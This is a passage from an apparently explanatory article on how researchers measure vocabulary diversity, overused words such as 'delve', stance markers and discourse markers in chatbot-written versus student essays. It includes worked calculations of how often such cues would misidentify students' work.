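Three other measures differ in the same direction. The models distribute their words slightly more evenly, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 on a measure derived from entropy, against 0.97 for people. They use slightly more words that share a meaning. They also repeat a word within 20 words of its last use less often, scoring between 4.8 and 8.7 for such repetitions, against 16.4 for people.

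Kendro and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how to separate two groups, on MATTR and these three other measures. They left out the number of words and types so that the program could not rely on essay length. It correctly classified 70 of 72 essays that were not in its training data (97.2 per cent), misclassifying one model essay and one human essay. Close repetition contributed most to its accuracy, followed by MATTR.

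This is far better than the MTLD scores in the main study could achieve, but a school could not rely on the figure. Only 46 of the 72 test essays were by people, so one error gives a false positive rate of 2.2 per cent, and with so few essays the true rate could easily be above 10 per cent. All the essays also answer the same question, so the program was not tested on other topics, where both people and models might repeat themselves more or less. MATTR alone would do worse. The lowest-scoring model essay had 40.2 types per 50 words, and if the human scores follow a bell curve, about 18 per cent of the human essays score higher than that.

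Essay length is another concern, since the models averaged 350 to 543 words and the people about 270. Length probably does not explain the MATTR results, because MATTR is nearly independent of it and GPT-4.5, which wrote the shortest essays of the four models, scored higher than GPT-4, which wrote the longest. But the people seem to have stopped soon after reaching the 250-word minimum. They were paid a flat fee, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have hurried. Students writing for a grade might choose their words more carefully. Some participants may also have used a chatbot, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

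The preprint concludes that language models in general do not write with the lexical diversity of people. The peer-reviewed version, *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With “Human-Like” Lexical Diversity?* (2026), keeps the results but limits the conclusion to ChatGPT's answers to the one essay question.

### Why the studies disagree

These results seem to contradict the survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc, who write that researchers "almost universally" find AI text much less diverse than human text. They cite seven studies for this and only two that found the opposite. One of the two, by Zindela, is about argumentative essays. The survey's introduction lists Herbold's study among those that found lower diversity, but that study found it only for GPT-3.5. A later section reports the results for the two models correctly.

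The choice of model explains some of the disagreement, because more than half of the studies in the survey used GPT-3.5, the only model in the main study that scored below the students. But it can't explain all of it. GPT-3.5 scored well below the human writers in the main study and well above them in Kendro's study. GPT-4 was far more varied than GPT-3.5 in the main study, but the two did not differ significantly in Kendro's (41.5 for GPT-4 and 41.3 for GPT-3.5).

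The difference in prompts is a more plausible cause of this reversal than the difference in measures. MTLD and MATTR both give higher scores to text that repeats fewer words within a short stretch, so they should usually rank two groups in the same order. Herbold's prompt contained only a request for a short essay on a topic, and a model that answers in general terms has to keep using the words of the topic. Kendro's included a request for reasons and examples, and each example adds its own vocabulary. The two studies also accessed ChatGPT at different times, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 in between. Neither study tested the effect of the prompt by varying it for the same model.

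The human writers also differed. Herbold's students chose to post their essays on a forum for feedback, while Kendro's participants were adults doing a paid online task. If the students used a more varied vocabulary than the paid adults, the same model could score below the students and above the adults. Nobody has measured both groups with the same program, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to this difference.

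Studies of vocabulary also differ in whether they measure single texts or collections. One hundred essays by one model draw on a single vocabulary, rather than the vocabularies of 100 students, so they can contain fewer distinct words in total even if each essay is more varied than each student's. Some of the survey's evidence concerns vocabulary size or the number of unique words, which would be sensitive to this effect. A teacher with a single essay cannot observe this sameness across essays.

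Texts with a varied vocabulary can still resemble one another. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) had 18 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, write up to ten answers to each of 112 tasks. Mistral Large was in the middle of the group on MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, but it scored 91 out of 100 for starting its answers to the same task with the same five words. The median for all the models was 49.

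The researchers had planned to treat low diversity as a sign of bad AI writing, but had to abandon the idea because all 18 models had a higher average MTLD than the human texts in each of four genres (emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat). The comparison for essays is weak because the human texts were old blog posts, and the social media and chat messages were often too short for a reliable score. Emails allow the best comparison because the human and AI texts were of similar length. The human emails, from the energy company Enron, scored 101.5, while the models ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5). However, the Enron employees were not writing in response to the same tasks as the models, so part of the gap may come from what they were writing about.

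Together with Kendro's results, this suggests that unedited text from recent models has a more varied vocabulary than most people's writing, and that the advice to look for repetitive vocabulary is out of date. However, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports falling diversity between generations of models in news text. A high score also doesn't indicate that a chatbot was the sole writer. In *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), learners of English who wrote with the help of more advanced models produced essays with a higher MTLD. The increase was largest among the strongest students, whose vocabulary a teacher would expect to be varied anyway.

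## Words that chatbots overuse

MTLD and MATTR measure how often a writer repeats words, but teachers tend to notice particular words. Times Higher Education reported that lecturers who complained about AI-generated coursework named "delve" and "multifaceted" among the telltale signs. Researchers have used word counts to compile lists of such words, and some have tracked those words through years of real student work.

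### How to build a list

A program can find overused words by comparing a chatbot's texts with people's texts, ideally on the same topics. It can also compare texts from before ChatGPT's release with later texts of the same kind. The second method doesn't require guessing which models and prompts people use, but it also picks up words from new topics that people have started writing about since 2022.

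The program counts every word in the student and chatbot collections and ranks the words by the difference in counts. The counts below are invented and are for 100,000 words from each collection.

| Word | Students | Chatbot | Ratio | Excess | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 7 | 6.2 |
| crucial | 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 50 | 39.6 |
| these | 300 | 390 | 1.3 | 90 | 11.8 |

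Each way of ranking puts a different word first. The ratio favours rare words and the excess favours common ones. Log-likelihood, which Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, use to rank words, also takes into account how much evidence there is. For two collections of equal size the formula is

G = 2 × [a·ln(a/E) + b·ln(b/E)]

where a and b are the two counts and E is their average. For "crucial", E is 35, so G = 2 × [10·ln(10/35) + 60·ln(60/35)] = 39.6. For a single word, any G above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. But a researcher who tests 10,000 words has to require a G of about 21 to keep the probability of even one false positive at 5 per cent, and only "crucial" passes that threshold.

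The ratio for "delve" is the highest and also the least certain. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96·√(1/a + 1/b)) to the ratio multiplied by it, where a and b are the word's counts in the chatbot and student essays. That gives 3.1 to 11.7 for "crucial" and 1.0 to 64 for "delve". The counts are therefore consistent with a chatbot using "delve" anywhere from as often as students do to 64 times as often.

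If no student had used "delve", calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to every count. The ratio is then 8.5/1.5, or 5.7, when one student uses the word once, and 8.5/0.5, or 17, when no student does, so a single use changes the ratio threefold. The real uncertainty is even larger, because the formula treats every use as independent, but a writer who has used a word once is more likely to use it again.

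### Style words and topic words

Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025), in *More human than human?*, compared 30 essays by GPT-3.5 with 30 by undergraduates at an Australian university who were writing in their second language. Each student had chosen a different topic, and GPT-3.5 wrote about the same 30 topics. The students averaged 1,170 words and the model 896. To rank the words, the researchers used the log odds ratio:

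log OR = ln[ (a + 0.5)(d + 0.5) / ((b + 0.5)(c + 0.5)) ]

Here a and b are the number of times the word occurs in the model's essays and the students' essays, and c and d are the corresponding counts of all other words. A positive value means the word is more typical of GPT-3.5.

The model's list contains "crucial", "essential", "contribute" and "addressing", which fit almost any essay. It also contains "vehicles" and "fiscal", which come from essays on electric vehicles and fiscal austerity. The students' list has "YouTube", "seafood" and "radioactive" as well as plain words such as "other" and "different". In a collection of 30 essays, one student's enthusiasm for a subject can put a word on the list. Context matters too. Zhang and Crosthwaite took "play" and "initiatives", both high on the model's list, as signs that GPT-3.5 often discussed new projects or plans. But the phrase "crucial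 role" occurs 19 times in the model's essays, so many uses of "play" probably come from "play a crucial role".

The published log odds ratios also conflict with the article's own word counts. "Sleep" occurs 107 times in GPT-3.5's essays and 135 times in the students' essays, which contain about 30 per cent more text. The rates are almost the same, yet the word's log odds ratio of 1.54 implies odds nearly five times as high for the model. "Emotional" occurs 81 times in each collection, but its ratio of 2.69 implies odds about 15 times as high. The counts are a safer guide. GPT-3.5 used "challenges" 112 times, "potential" 94 times and "essential" 64 times. None of these is among the students' 20 most frequent words, so the students used each of them 58 times at most.

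Miletić and Falk found the same mixture of topic and style words in papers on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They compared 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Some of the biggest changes reflect the research itself, such as the rise of "prompt". Others reflect style, with "utilize" and "comprehensive" becoming more common while "use" and "good" declined. To trace the changes to language models, they had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers and looked for words whose frequency changed there too. Rewriting a passage doesn't change its topic, so a word that becomes more common in both comparisons is probably a style word.

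### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Most studies of student writing borrow from the method or the word list of *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025). The term "excess vocabulary" comes from excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. The researchers counted how many biomedical abstracts contained each word and extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get an expected share for 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was low, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

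The researchers sorted the excess words by hand. The ones from the COVID pandemic were almost all content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the excess words were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

The gap for a group of words also gives a minimum estimate of chatbot use. The gap was 13.4 percentage points for ten common style words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", and 13.6 for a separate set of 291 rarer words. Kobak and colleagues concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts.

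*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) shows that this minimum is far too low. In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", 17 points more than the 33 per cent predicted by the earlier trend. But a chatbot can only add "these" to the 67 per cent of abstracts that would otherwise lack it, so one must have written or edited at least 17/67, or 25 per cent, of all abstracts. With larger sets of words and the full text of papers, the estimate for that month is 89 per cent. This estimate assumes that without chatbots people's vocabulary would have followed the old trend.

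### Students' writing before and after ChatGPT

The largest collection of student texts comes from a free massive open online course (MOOC) on the ethics of AI by the University of Helsinki and its partners. In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025) analysed 56,878 answers by 3,582 participants. They compared 21,869 answers from before ChatGPT's release with 22,227 from December 2023 to October 2024, leaving out the year in between. For each answer, they divided a word's count by the answer's length in tokens, then averaged the results over all the answers. "Foster" became 10.8 times as frequent, "delve" 10.5 times and "crucial" 7.6 times. "Important" became about a fifth less frequent, but that change was not significant.

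The answers also grew from 150.5 to 230.1 tokens on average, with a sharp jump around March 2023. Their type-token ratio fell from 0.617 to 0.577, which the extra length alone could explain. The essay questions stayed the same throughout, but "generative AI" became more than 50 times as frequent as the world around the participants changed. Ranking all words by relative increase in frequency would have put it far above "delve". Leppänen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing words that earlier studies had linked to chatbots.

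Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, collected 1,619 reports from an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. Students chose from the same four datasets every semester, so changes in topic probably don't explain changes in vocabulary. The researchers compared 691 reports from 2021 and 2022 with 758 from 2024 and 2025. They also had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) continue extracts from scientific papers, and combined the 50 verbs that each model used most into a list of 97.

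Of the 97 verbs, 39 became significantly more frequent in the students' reports, 4 became less frequent and 53 did not change significantly. This mix is unsurprising, since the list contains the verbs that models use most, and people use many of those just as often. "Enhance" rose from 14 uses to 122. The article reports this as an 8.71-fold increase, but the later reports contain about 15 per cent more text, so the rate rose 7.6-fold. "Underscore" rose from no uses to 35, in phrases such as "underscored by an F-test", but those uses can come from at most 35 of the 758 reports, fewer than 5 per cent.

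The words used with some verbs changed more than the verbs' frequency suggests. Before ChatGPT, "offer" mostly described what businesses do, such as offering bike rentals. Later, students wrote that results "offer valuable perspectives", a change that word counts alone don't show.

The third study, Mak and Walasek's *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* (2025), covers the longest period. It analysed 4,820 reports that 2,000 psychology undergraduates submitted between 2016 and 2025. According to the University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* (2025), the reports contain 17 million words, which is about 3,500 per report. The study tracked eight words that earlier research had linked to ChatGPT. Colando and colleagues list them as "crucial", "comprehensive", "intricate", "pivotal", "delve", "underscore", "utilise" and "align", including their other forms. Use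 of these words surged until 2024 and then fell in 2025.

The reports also became more formal and more positive in tone, but grades and examiners' feedback did not change. When Mak and Walasek had GPT models rewrite reports from before ChatGPT, the rewritten versions were closer to the later reports in style and tone. This supports the idea that chatbots caused the changes, though it does not identify which students used one. None of the students declared using AI, despite clear guidelines.

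### What the list reveals about one essay

The table gives the number of uses a teacher should expect in a 300-word essay for seven of the nine words in the Helsinki study. The study's rates are per token, and 300 words make about 340 tokens, including punctuation. The table omits "these", which is too common to be useful, and "important", whose rate did not rise.

| Word | Change in rate | Expected uses, before ChatGPT | Expected uses, December 2023 or later |
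|---|---|---|---|
| delve | × 10.5 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| foster | × 10.8 | 0.019 | 0.205 |
| crucial | × 7.6 | 0.040 | 0.306 |
| critical | × 4.1 | 0.043 | 0.176 |
| leverage | × 3.8 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| significant | × 3.1 | 0.088 | 0.271 |
| potential | × 2.7 | 0.226 | 0.601 |
| All seven | × 3.8 | 0.42 | 1.59 |

"Delve" would occur about once in 1,000 essays at the old rate and once in 100 at the new one, so its absence is almost no evidence either way. Even text written entirely by a chatbot often lacks any particular word that chatbots overuse. GPT-3.5 used "essential" 64 times in the roughly 27,000 words that Zhang and Crosthwaite collected, or 0.7 times per 300 words. If those uses occurred at random, about half of all 300-word passages would not contain the word.

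The presence of "delve" is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how many of the class's essays came from chatbots. If half of the later Helsinki answers came from chatbots (nobody knows the true share) and students kept using the word at the old rate, the chatbots' answers would have to contain "delve" about 20 times as often as the students' own. At that ratio, about 95 per cent of the essays with "delve" would be the chatbot's in a class where a chatbot wrote half the essays, but only about 51 per cent would be in a class where it wrote one in 20. In the second class, an accusation based on the word would be wrong about half the time.

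Counting several words together gives a teacher stronger evidence than counting one. If the seven words occur independently and at a constant rate, 35 per cent of 300-word essays from before ChatGPT would contain at least one of them, 7 per cent at least two and 1 per cent at least three. For the later population the shares are 80, 47 and 22 per cent. A teacher who flagged every essay with two or more of the words would therefore wrongly accuse about 7 in every 100 students who write as the early participants did. The teacher would also miss more than half of the later answers, although some of those are the students' own work and should not be flagged. The real error rate could easily be higher, because some writers favour these words and some topics call for them. "Potential" and "significant", for example, are hard to avoid in an essay about the risks of AI.

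A longer list does not solve the problem. Holzwarth and colleagues used 251 marker words to compare countries, and 83 per cent of the papers from 2022 already contained at least one of them. Those papers are typically about 5,000 words long, so an author has many chances to use a word such as "comprehensive". The method still works for a million papers because it measures the rise in that share, from 83 per cent in 2022 to 95 per cent in 2025. A single paper has no such baseline. Kobak and colleagues state that their analysis cannot identify individual abstracts.

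### Newer models and changing habits

Models do not all favour the same words. In the statistics study, only 17 verbs were among the 50 most frequent for all four models. The four lists contained 97 different verbs in total, compared with 50 if the lists had been identical and 200 if they had not overlapped. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and come from three companies, so the differences may reflect the company as much as the generation. Colando and colleagues cite a finding by Reinhart and colleagues that OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation use "camaraderie", "palpable" and "tapestry" more than 100 times as often as people do. "Tapestry" is an unlikely word in a statistics report, so a word list that works for short stories may have no matches in coursework.

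Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of the 379 style words from 2024 were still more common across biomedical abstracts in 2025 than in 2022. The models used for the 2025 abstracts may be older than the publication dates suggest, since papers take months to appear in journals.

In 2025, however, the eight words became less common in students' reports at Warwick. Mak and Walasek suggest that students were masking their use of chatbots. This is plausible, because "delve" was notorious by then and a student can delete the word or tell the chatbot to avoid it. But newer versions of ChatGPT may also have used the eight words less, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations by counting words in students' reports. The Carnegie Mellon totals don't help because they combine 2024 and 2025.

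People may also be picking up these words from chatbots. Leppänen and colleagues raise the possibility that learners of English who practise with chatbots adopt their habits, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence of similar borrowing in spoken English. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite research on authors who deliberately avoid the marker words. They say it is unclear which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be small and slow compared with the effect of chatbots editing text directly.

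Both habits make the list less accurate for a teacher. More AI essays go undetected when people avoid the listed words, and the false positive rate rises when people adopt them. Researchers would miss that rise if they measured the rate on essays written before ChatGPT, and almost all essays that can safely be assumed human are that old.

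## Modal verbs, epistemic markers and the writer's stance

"School uniforms reduce bullying" presents a claim as a fact. "School uniforms might reduce bullying" weakens the claim with a modal verb, and "I think school uniforms reduce bullying" uses an epistemic marker to present it as the writer's opinion. Linguists use the term "stance" for how certain writers are of a claim, how they feel about it and how visible they make themselves. Most comparisons find fewer stance markers in ChatGPT's essays than in students' essays, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which words the researchers count.

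### How a program finds them

Herbold and colleagues identified modal verbs with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They used a word list to find other modal expressions of certainty or doubt, such as "definitely" and "potentially". For epistemic markers, they searched for phrases like "I think", "it is believed" and "in my opinion", using a list from an earlier study of debates.

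In the sentence "I think schools should definitely teach cooperation, because workers must share tasks and may need to compromise", a program should count three modal verbs ("should", "must" and "may") and two epistemic markers ("I think" and "definitely"). It would probably miss "need to", which expresses obligation much as "must" does, because taggers usually label "need" as an ordinary verb.

A plain word search makes cruder mistakes, such as counting the month of May as a modal verb, and it can find "may" inside "maybe". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which counts similar words in chatbots' answers, avoids the second mistake by matching whole words only. It also ignores a word like "clearly" if "not" or another negation is among the three words before it. But unless the program treats each sentence separately, that rule would also discard the "clearly"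 in "Uniforms do not help. Clearly, schools need another plan."

Phrase lists can miscount opinion markers. "The way I think about school has changed" contains "I think" but no opinion marker. A list that contains only "I believe" misses "I strongly believe", and one that contains only the correct spelling of "in my opinion" misses "in my opinon", an error a learner might easily make. Each missed phrase makes a student's essay look more like a chatbot's. The list also includes "it is believed", which attributes a claim to unnamed other people, so the measure doesn't count only personal opinions.

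### Modals per essay and per 100 words

In the main study, students averaged 10.84 modals, GPT-3.5 8.97 and GPT-4 6.12. The study concludes that students use modals more than GPT-3.5 (d = 0.39) or GPT-4 (d = 1.08). These averages are almost certainly counts per essay, because they are too high to be rates per sentence or per 100 words.

Dividing the counts by the average number of words and sentences per essay adjusts for the students' longer essays:

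| | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modals, as published | 10.84 | 8.97 | 6.12 |
| Modals per 100 words | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Modals per sentence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

GPT-3.5 used about 13 per cent more modals than the students for the same amount of text, which reverses the published finding. GPT-4 still used fewer, but the gap shrinks from 44 to 25 per cent.

The effect sizes change too. Dividing each group's standard deviation by its average essay length gives a d of −0.26 for the students against GPT-3.5 and 0.55 against GPT-4. These values are approximate because essays within a group also differ in length. With 90 essays in each group, a d of −0.26 could still be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that GPT-3.5 used modals about as often as the students did.

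In a later study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues compared 520 answers by politicians, journalists and other panel members on the BBC debate programme Question Time with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same questions in the role of the same people. They found no significant difference in modals per sentence.

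### Which modal verbs matter

Adding all the modals together hides large differences between them. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted only seven expressions of obligation: "must", "should", "ought to", "need to", "have to", "has to" and "had to". They compared 150 essays by American pupils in the 8th and 10th grades with 150 that GPT-4o wrote from the same prompts when told to write as a student. The pupils used 52.9 such expressions per 10,000 words and GPT-4o used 25.3, or about 1.6 against 0.8 in a 300-word essay.

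How often a chatbot uses a particular verb depends on the genre. GPT-4o hardly ever used "need to" in these essays (0.3 per 10,000 words, against the pupils' 7.7), but in a collection of answers to questions, ChatGPT used it more than people did (8.7 against 6.4). A teacher who took frequent use of "need to" as a sign of a chatbot, based on ChatGPT's answers, would misjudge these essays.

Even when average rates differ twofold, the rate in a single essay is weak evidence of who wrote it. The pupil's essay had the higher rate in only 57 per cent of the 149 pairs that Hart and colleagues could compare. They also examined 1,925 documents of ten kinds, written by people and by eight models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. Their published test statistic, 393,842 out of 997 × 928 = 925,216 possible pairs of a human and an AI document, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. This is only slightly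 better than guessing, though student writing had one of the largest gaps between human and AI documents of the ten kinds.

### "I think" and "in my opinion"

The main study reports values for epistemic markers of 0.06 for the students, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and 0.00 for GPT-4. These are small enough that they could be rates per sentence, the unit in the Question Time study. Both models differ greatly from the students (d = 1.01 for GPT-3.5 and 1.53 for GPT-4), and the difference between the students and GPT-4 is larger on this measure than on any of the other six.

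The students' essays average 18.98 sentences, so a rate of 0.06 epistemic markers per sentence gives 0.06 × 18.98 = 1.14 markers per essay. If the markers occur at random, following a Poisson distribution, about a third of the essays (e^(−1.14) = 0.32) would contain none. The published standard deviation of 0.06 per sentence supports this estimate, since random scatter would produce √1.14 = 1.07 markers per essay, or 0.056 per sentence.

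By the same calculation, 78 per cent of GPT-3.5's essays would have no marker. GPT-4's rate of 0.00 could be anything below 0.005 before rounding, so at least 94 per cent of its essays would have none. A teacher who flagged every essay without an epistemic marker would catch nearly all of GPT-4's essays, but would also wrongly flag about one student in three. The share of students wrongly flagged could be higher in a class whose teacher discourages the first person.

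The presence of a marker such as "I think" is stronger evidence that a student wrote an essay than its absence is that a model did. About 68 per cent of the students' essays would contain at least one marker, against 22 per cent of GPT-3.5's and at most 6 per cent of GPT-4's. A student's essay would therefore be at least 11 times as likely as one by GPT-4 to contain a marker, unless someone has told the model to sound personal.

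The difference also appears in speech. The preprint *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) reports that real Question Time panel members used epistemic markers far more often than GPT-4 Turbo did when it imitated them (d = 1.05). Live answers contain more phrases like "I think" than prepared text, so the gap would probably be smaller, but still present, if the panel members had written their answers.

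### Hedges, boosters and self-mention

In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) measured stance more broadly, using about 140 words and phrases in four categories. Hedges ("perhaps", "could") leave room for doubt, and boosters ("certainly", "must") express conviction. Attitude markers ("unfortunately", "important") show how the writer feels about a claim, and self-mention covers first-person words such as "I". They compared 145 essays by British students with 145 of similar length by GPT-4, on topics such as boxing, fox hunting and the European Union.

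Jiang and Hyland checked every match by hand. For example, they excluded "may" where it gives permission and counted "we" only where it leaves out the reader, so a program that only searches for words would not reproduce their numbers exactly. They each classified a 10 per cent sample independently and agreed on 96 per cent of it.

A companion study, Jiang and Hyland's *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (2025), counted engagement markers, which address readers or draw them into the argument. Both articles give the same word counts (78,060 for the student essays and 72,819 for the GPT-4 essays), so they almost certainly analyse the same texts. The table combines both studies' results, in uses per 1,000 words.

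| | Examples | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "would", "perhaps" | 21.25 | 7.46 |
| Boosters | "must", "of course" | 9.88 | 3.05 |
| Attitude markers | "unfortunately", "essential" | 3.22 | 1.68 |
| Self-mention | "I", "me" | 3.20 | 0.08 |
| **All stance markers** | | **37.55** | **12.26** |
| Reader mentions | "you", "we" (including the reader) | 6.39 | 2.20 |
| Directives | "consider", "we need to" | 6.12 | 1.84 |
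| Appeals to shared knowledge | "obviously", "traditionally" | 1.59 | 1.28 |
| Questions | "Can we expect this?" | 1.72 | 0.08 |
| Personal asides | "(hopefully in the near future)" | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| **All engagement markers** | | **16.99** | **5.40** |

In both studies, GPT-4 used about a third as many markers as the students. All the differences in the table are large except the one for appeals to shared knowledge. The mix of stance markers was similar, however. Both used hedges most, followed by boosters, attitude markers and self-mention, and hedges made up 57 per cent of the students' stance markers and 61 per cent of GPT-4's.

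The word "would" accounts for more than half of the difference in hedges. The students used it 599 times and GPT-4 used it 18 times. Without it, the rates are 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words for the students and 7.2 for GPT-4. Some researchers do not count "would" as a hedge, and it is missing from the list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. The essay topics probably encouraged its use, since an essay on whether to ban boxing has to discuss what would happen after a ban.

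Other words on the list are about equally common in both sets of essays, or more common in GPT-4's. "Must" occurs 84 times in the students' essays and 83 times in GPT-4's, and "might" occurs 23 and 24 times. GPT-4 used "often" 125 times and the students used it 49 times, while "essential" occurs 39 times in GPT-4's essays and 5 times in the students'. The claim that chatbots hedge less is therefore true of the total, but it would mislead a teacher who looked only for "often" or "might".

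Jiang and Hyland and Herbold's team agree most clearly that students use the first person more than GPT-4 does. Jiang and Hyland's British students used "think" or "believe" as boosters 142 times, compared with 6 times for GPT-4, and used "I" 243 times, compared with once. This finding is less likely to be an accident of one dataset because the two teams used different prompts, and Herbold's students were learners of English while Jiang and Hyland's were mostly native speakers. Both teams also found fewer modal verbs in GPT-4's essays, at least if "would" is included. *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), a third comparison by Jiang and Hyland, again finds fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays.

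The four stance categories overlap more than the table suggests. "I think" contains both a self-mention ("I") and a booster ("think"), so it can raise both rates. The categories also overlap across the two studies, because "must" is a booster in one and can be a directive in the other. Adding the two studies' totals would count some evidence twice.

### Questions and asides

The students' 145 essays contained 134 questions, and GPT-4's essays contained 6. Many of the students' questions were rhetorical, such as "But are we right to blame him?" in an essay about genetic engineering. The students' essays also contained 91 personal asides, usually in brackets, and GPT-4's contained none.

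These differences are striking, but most of the markers are too rare to show whether a student or GPT-4 wrote a particular essay. The students averaged 0.92 questions per essay. If the questions were spread at random, 40 per cent of the students' essays (e^(−0.92)) would contain none. The real share is probably higher, because a writer who asks one rhetorical question tends to ask several. At least 139 of GPT-4's 145 essays contained no questions, so having none is typical of GPT-4 but also common among students.

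The published standard deviations do not help refine this estimate. The article gives a standard deviation of 0.05 per 1,000 words for the students' questions, but the essays averaged about 540 words, so one extra question raises an essay's rate by almost 2 per 1,000 words. The figure therefore can't describe how much the essays differ from one another, and Jiang and Hyland's remark that GPT-4 varied less than the students rests on weak evidence.

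The article gives the number of reader mentions by students as 499 in its overview but 799 in its breakdown by pronoun. The table above uses the lower figure, and the higher one would raise the rate to 10.2 per 1,000 words. The distinction between a directive and an ordinary statement of obligation is also uncertain. The researchers excluded "every scientist should be a good judge" because it does not address the reader, yet one of their examples of a directive by ChatGPT begins "Measures should be put in place".

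At least one of the student essays was written before 1994, because its author looks forward to the completion of the Channel Tunnel, which opened that year. Nobody can have used a chatbot to write an essay that old, but students may write differently today. The comparison can't separate any such change from the difference between people and GPT-4.

### Why the essays are impersonal

Researchers have tested only some of the plausible explanations. One is that models learn mostly from formal, edited text such as books, reference works and web pages, where "have to" and "I think" are rare. Hart and colleagues tested this by comparing the rates they measured with those in the Google Books collection from 1920 to 2022. The models' rates fell within the range of published books, while the rates in people's informal writing were often higher.

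A second test gave less support to the idea that models copy the habits of published books. If they do, the expressions they use less often than people do should mainly be ones that have become rarer in books. The correlation was weakly in the opposite direction for the seven expressions of obligation (r = −0.31) and weakly in the expected direction for nine negative forms such as "cannot" (r = 0.26). These are too few data points to settle the question. Jiang and Hyland's results also pose a difficulty, because GPT-4 used fewer stance markers than published research articles, which are formal.

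Another explanation is tuning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and act as a helpful assistant, which may push it towards a neutral tone. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares tuned models with base models, which lack this further training. The base models were generally closer to human style, and a base version of Llama 3.1 was the closest. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarises the same result for English and Czech. This is good evidence that tuning changes style, but the comparison used broad dimensions of style. A direct test would count "I think" in essays by a base model and by its tuned version.

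Hart and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o used obligation words at similar rates in short stories, 9.7 and 7.6 per 10,000 words, compared with 25.7 for people. Eleven models that gave personal advice also used fewer of these words than people did. The researchers take this agreement between different companies' models as a sign that the cause lies in the training text the models share. However, the companies also tune their models for similar purposes, which could also explain the agreement, and the researchers accept that both causes probably contribute.

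Jiang and Hyland suggest that ChatGPT does not ask questions or anticipate objections because it does not write for a particular reader. They also attribute the missing asides to a design that favours coherence and conciseness. Both explanations are conjecture, since the two studies did not vary the described reader or the instructions. Jiang and Hyland acknowledge that words in their prompt, such as "persuasive", may have affected the results.

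The kind of argument may matter as well. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people argue from personal experience more often, while essays by language models rely more on statistics and logic. An argument from experience needs an "I", and a chatbot has no memories of school to describe. No experiment has yet separated this effect from tone, for instance by comparing only essays that use the same kinds of argument.

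The simplest explanation for the chatbot's few epistemic markers is that Herbold's prompt asked for an essay on a topic, not the writer's own view. But GPT-4 Turbo also rarely wrote "I think" in the Question Time study, where the prompt told it to answer as a particular person in a conversational tone.

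## Discourse markers and fixed phrases

In the main study, GPT-4 used far fewer discourse markers, the words and phrases that link statements, than the students did. Many teachers believe that chatbots overuse these markers, especially "moreover" and "furthermore".

### Which words count

Herbold and colleagues started from the list of markers in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators marked the words that link statements. They removed words that often have another function, such as "like", "for" and "in". An example is "Schools like ours have had uniforms for years. However, some parents object because uniforms are expensive." If "like" and "for" were on the list, a program would count four markers in this text, but only "however" and "because" link statements.

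If a word is removed from the list, the program also misses its rare use as a marker, such as "for" in "They stayed inside, for the rain was heavy." Many words that remain are ambiguous too. "Since" gives a reason in "since uniforms are expensive" and a date in "since 2010", and only a human check or a good parser can tell the two apart. The article doesn't specify whether "and" stayed on the list. It probably didn't, because "and" makes up 2 to 3 per cent of the words in ordinary English, and the students' rate for all markers combined was only about 3 per cent.

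A list based on newspaper articles may leave out phrases typical of essays, such as "in conclusion", "first of all" and "to sum up". Phrases missing from the list aren't counted for either human or AI essays.

### The rates in the main study

The published averages look like rates per sentence. The other two rows of the table are calculated from the average numbers of words and sentences per essay.

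| | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers per sentence, as published (standard deviation) | 0.57 (0.24) | 0.52 (0.19) | 0.36 (0.17) |
| Markers per essay | 10.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
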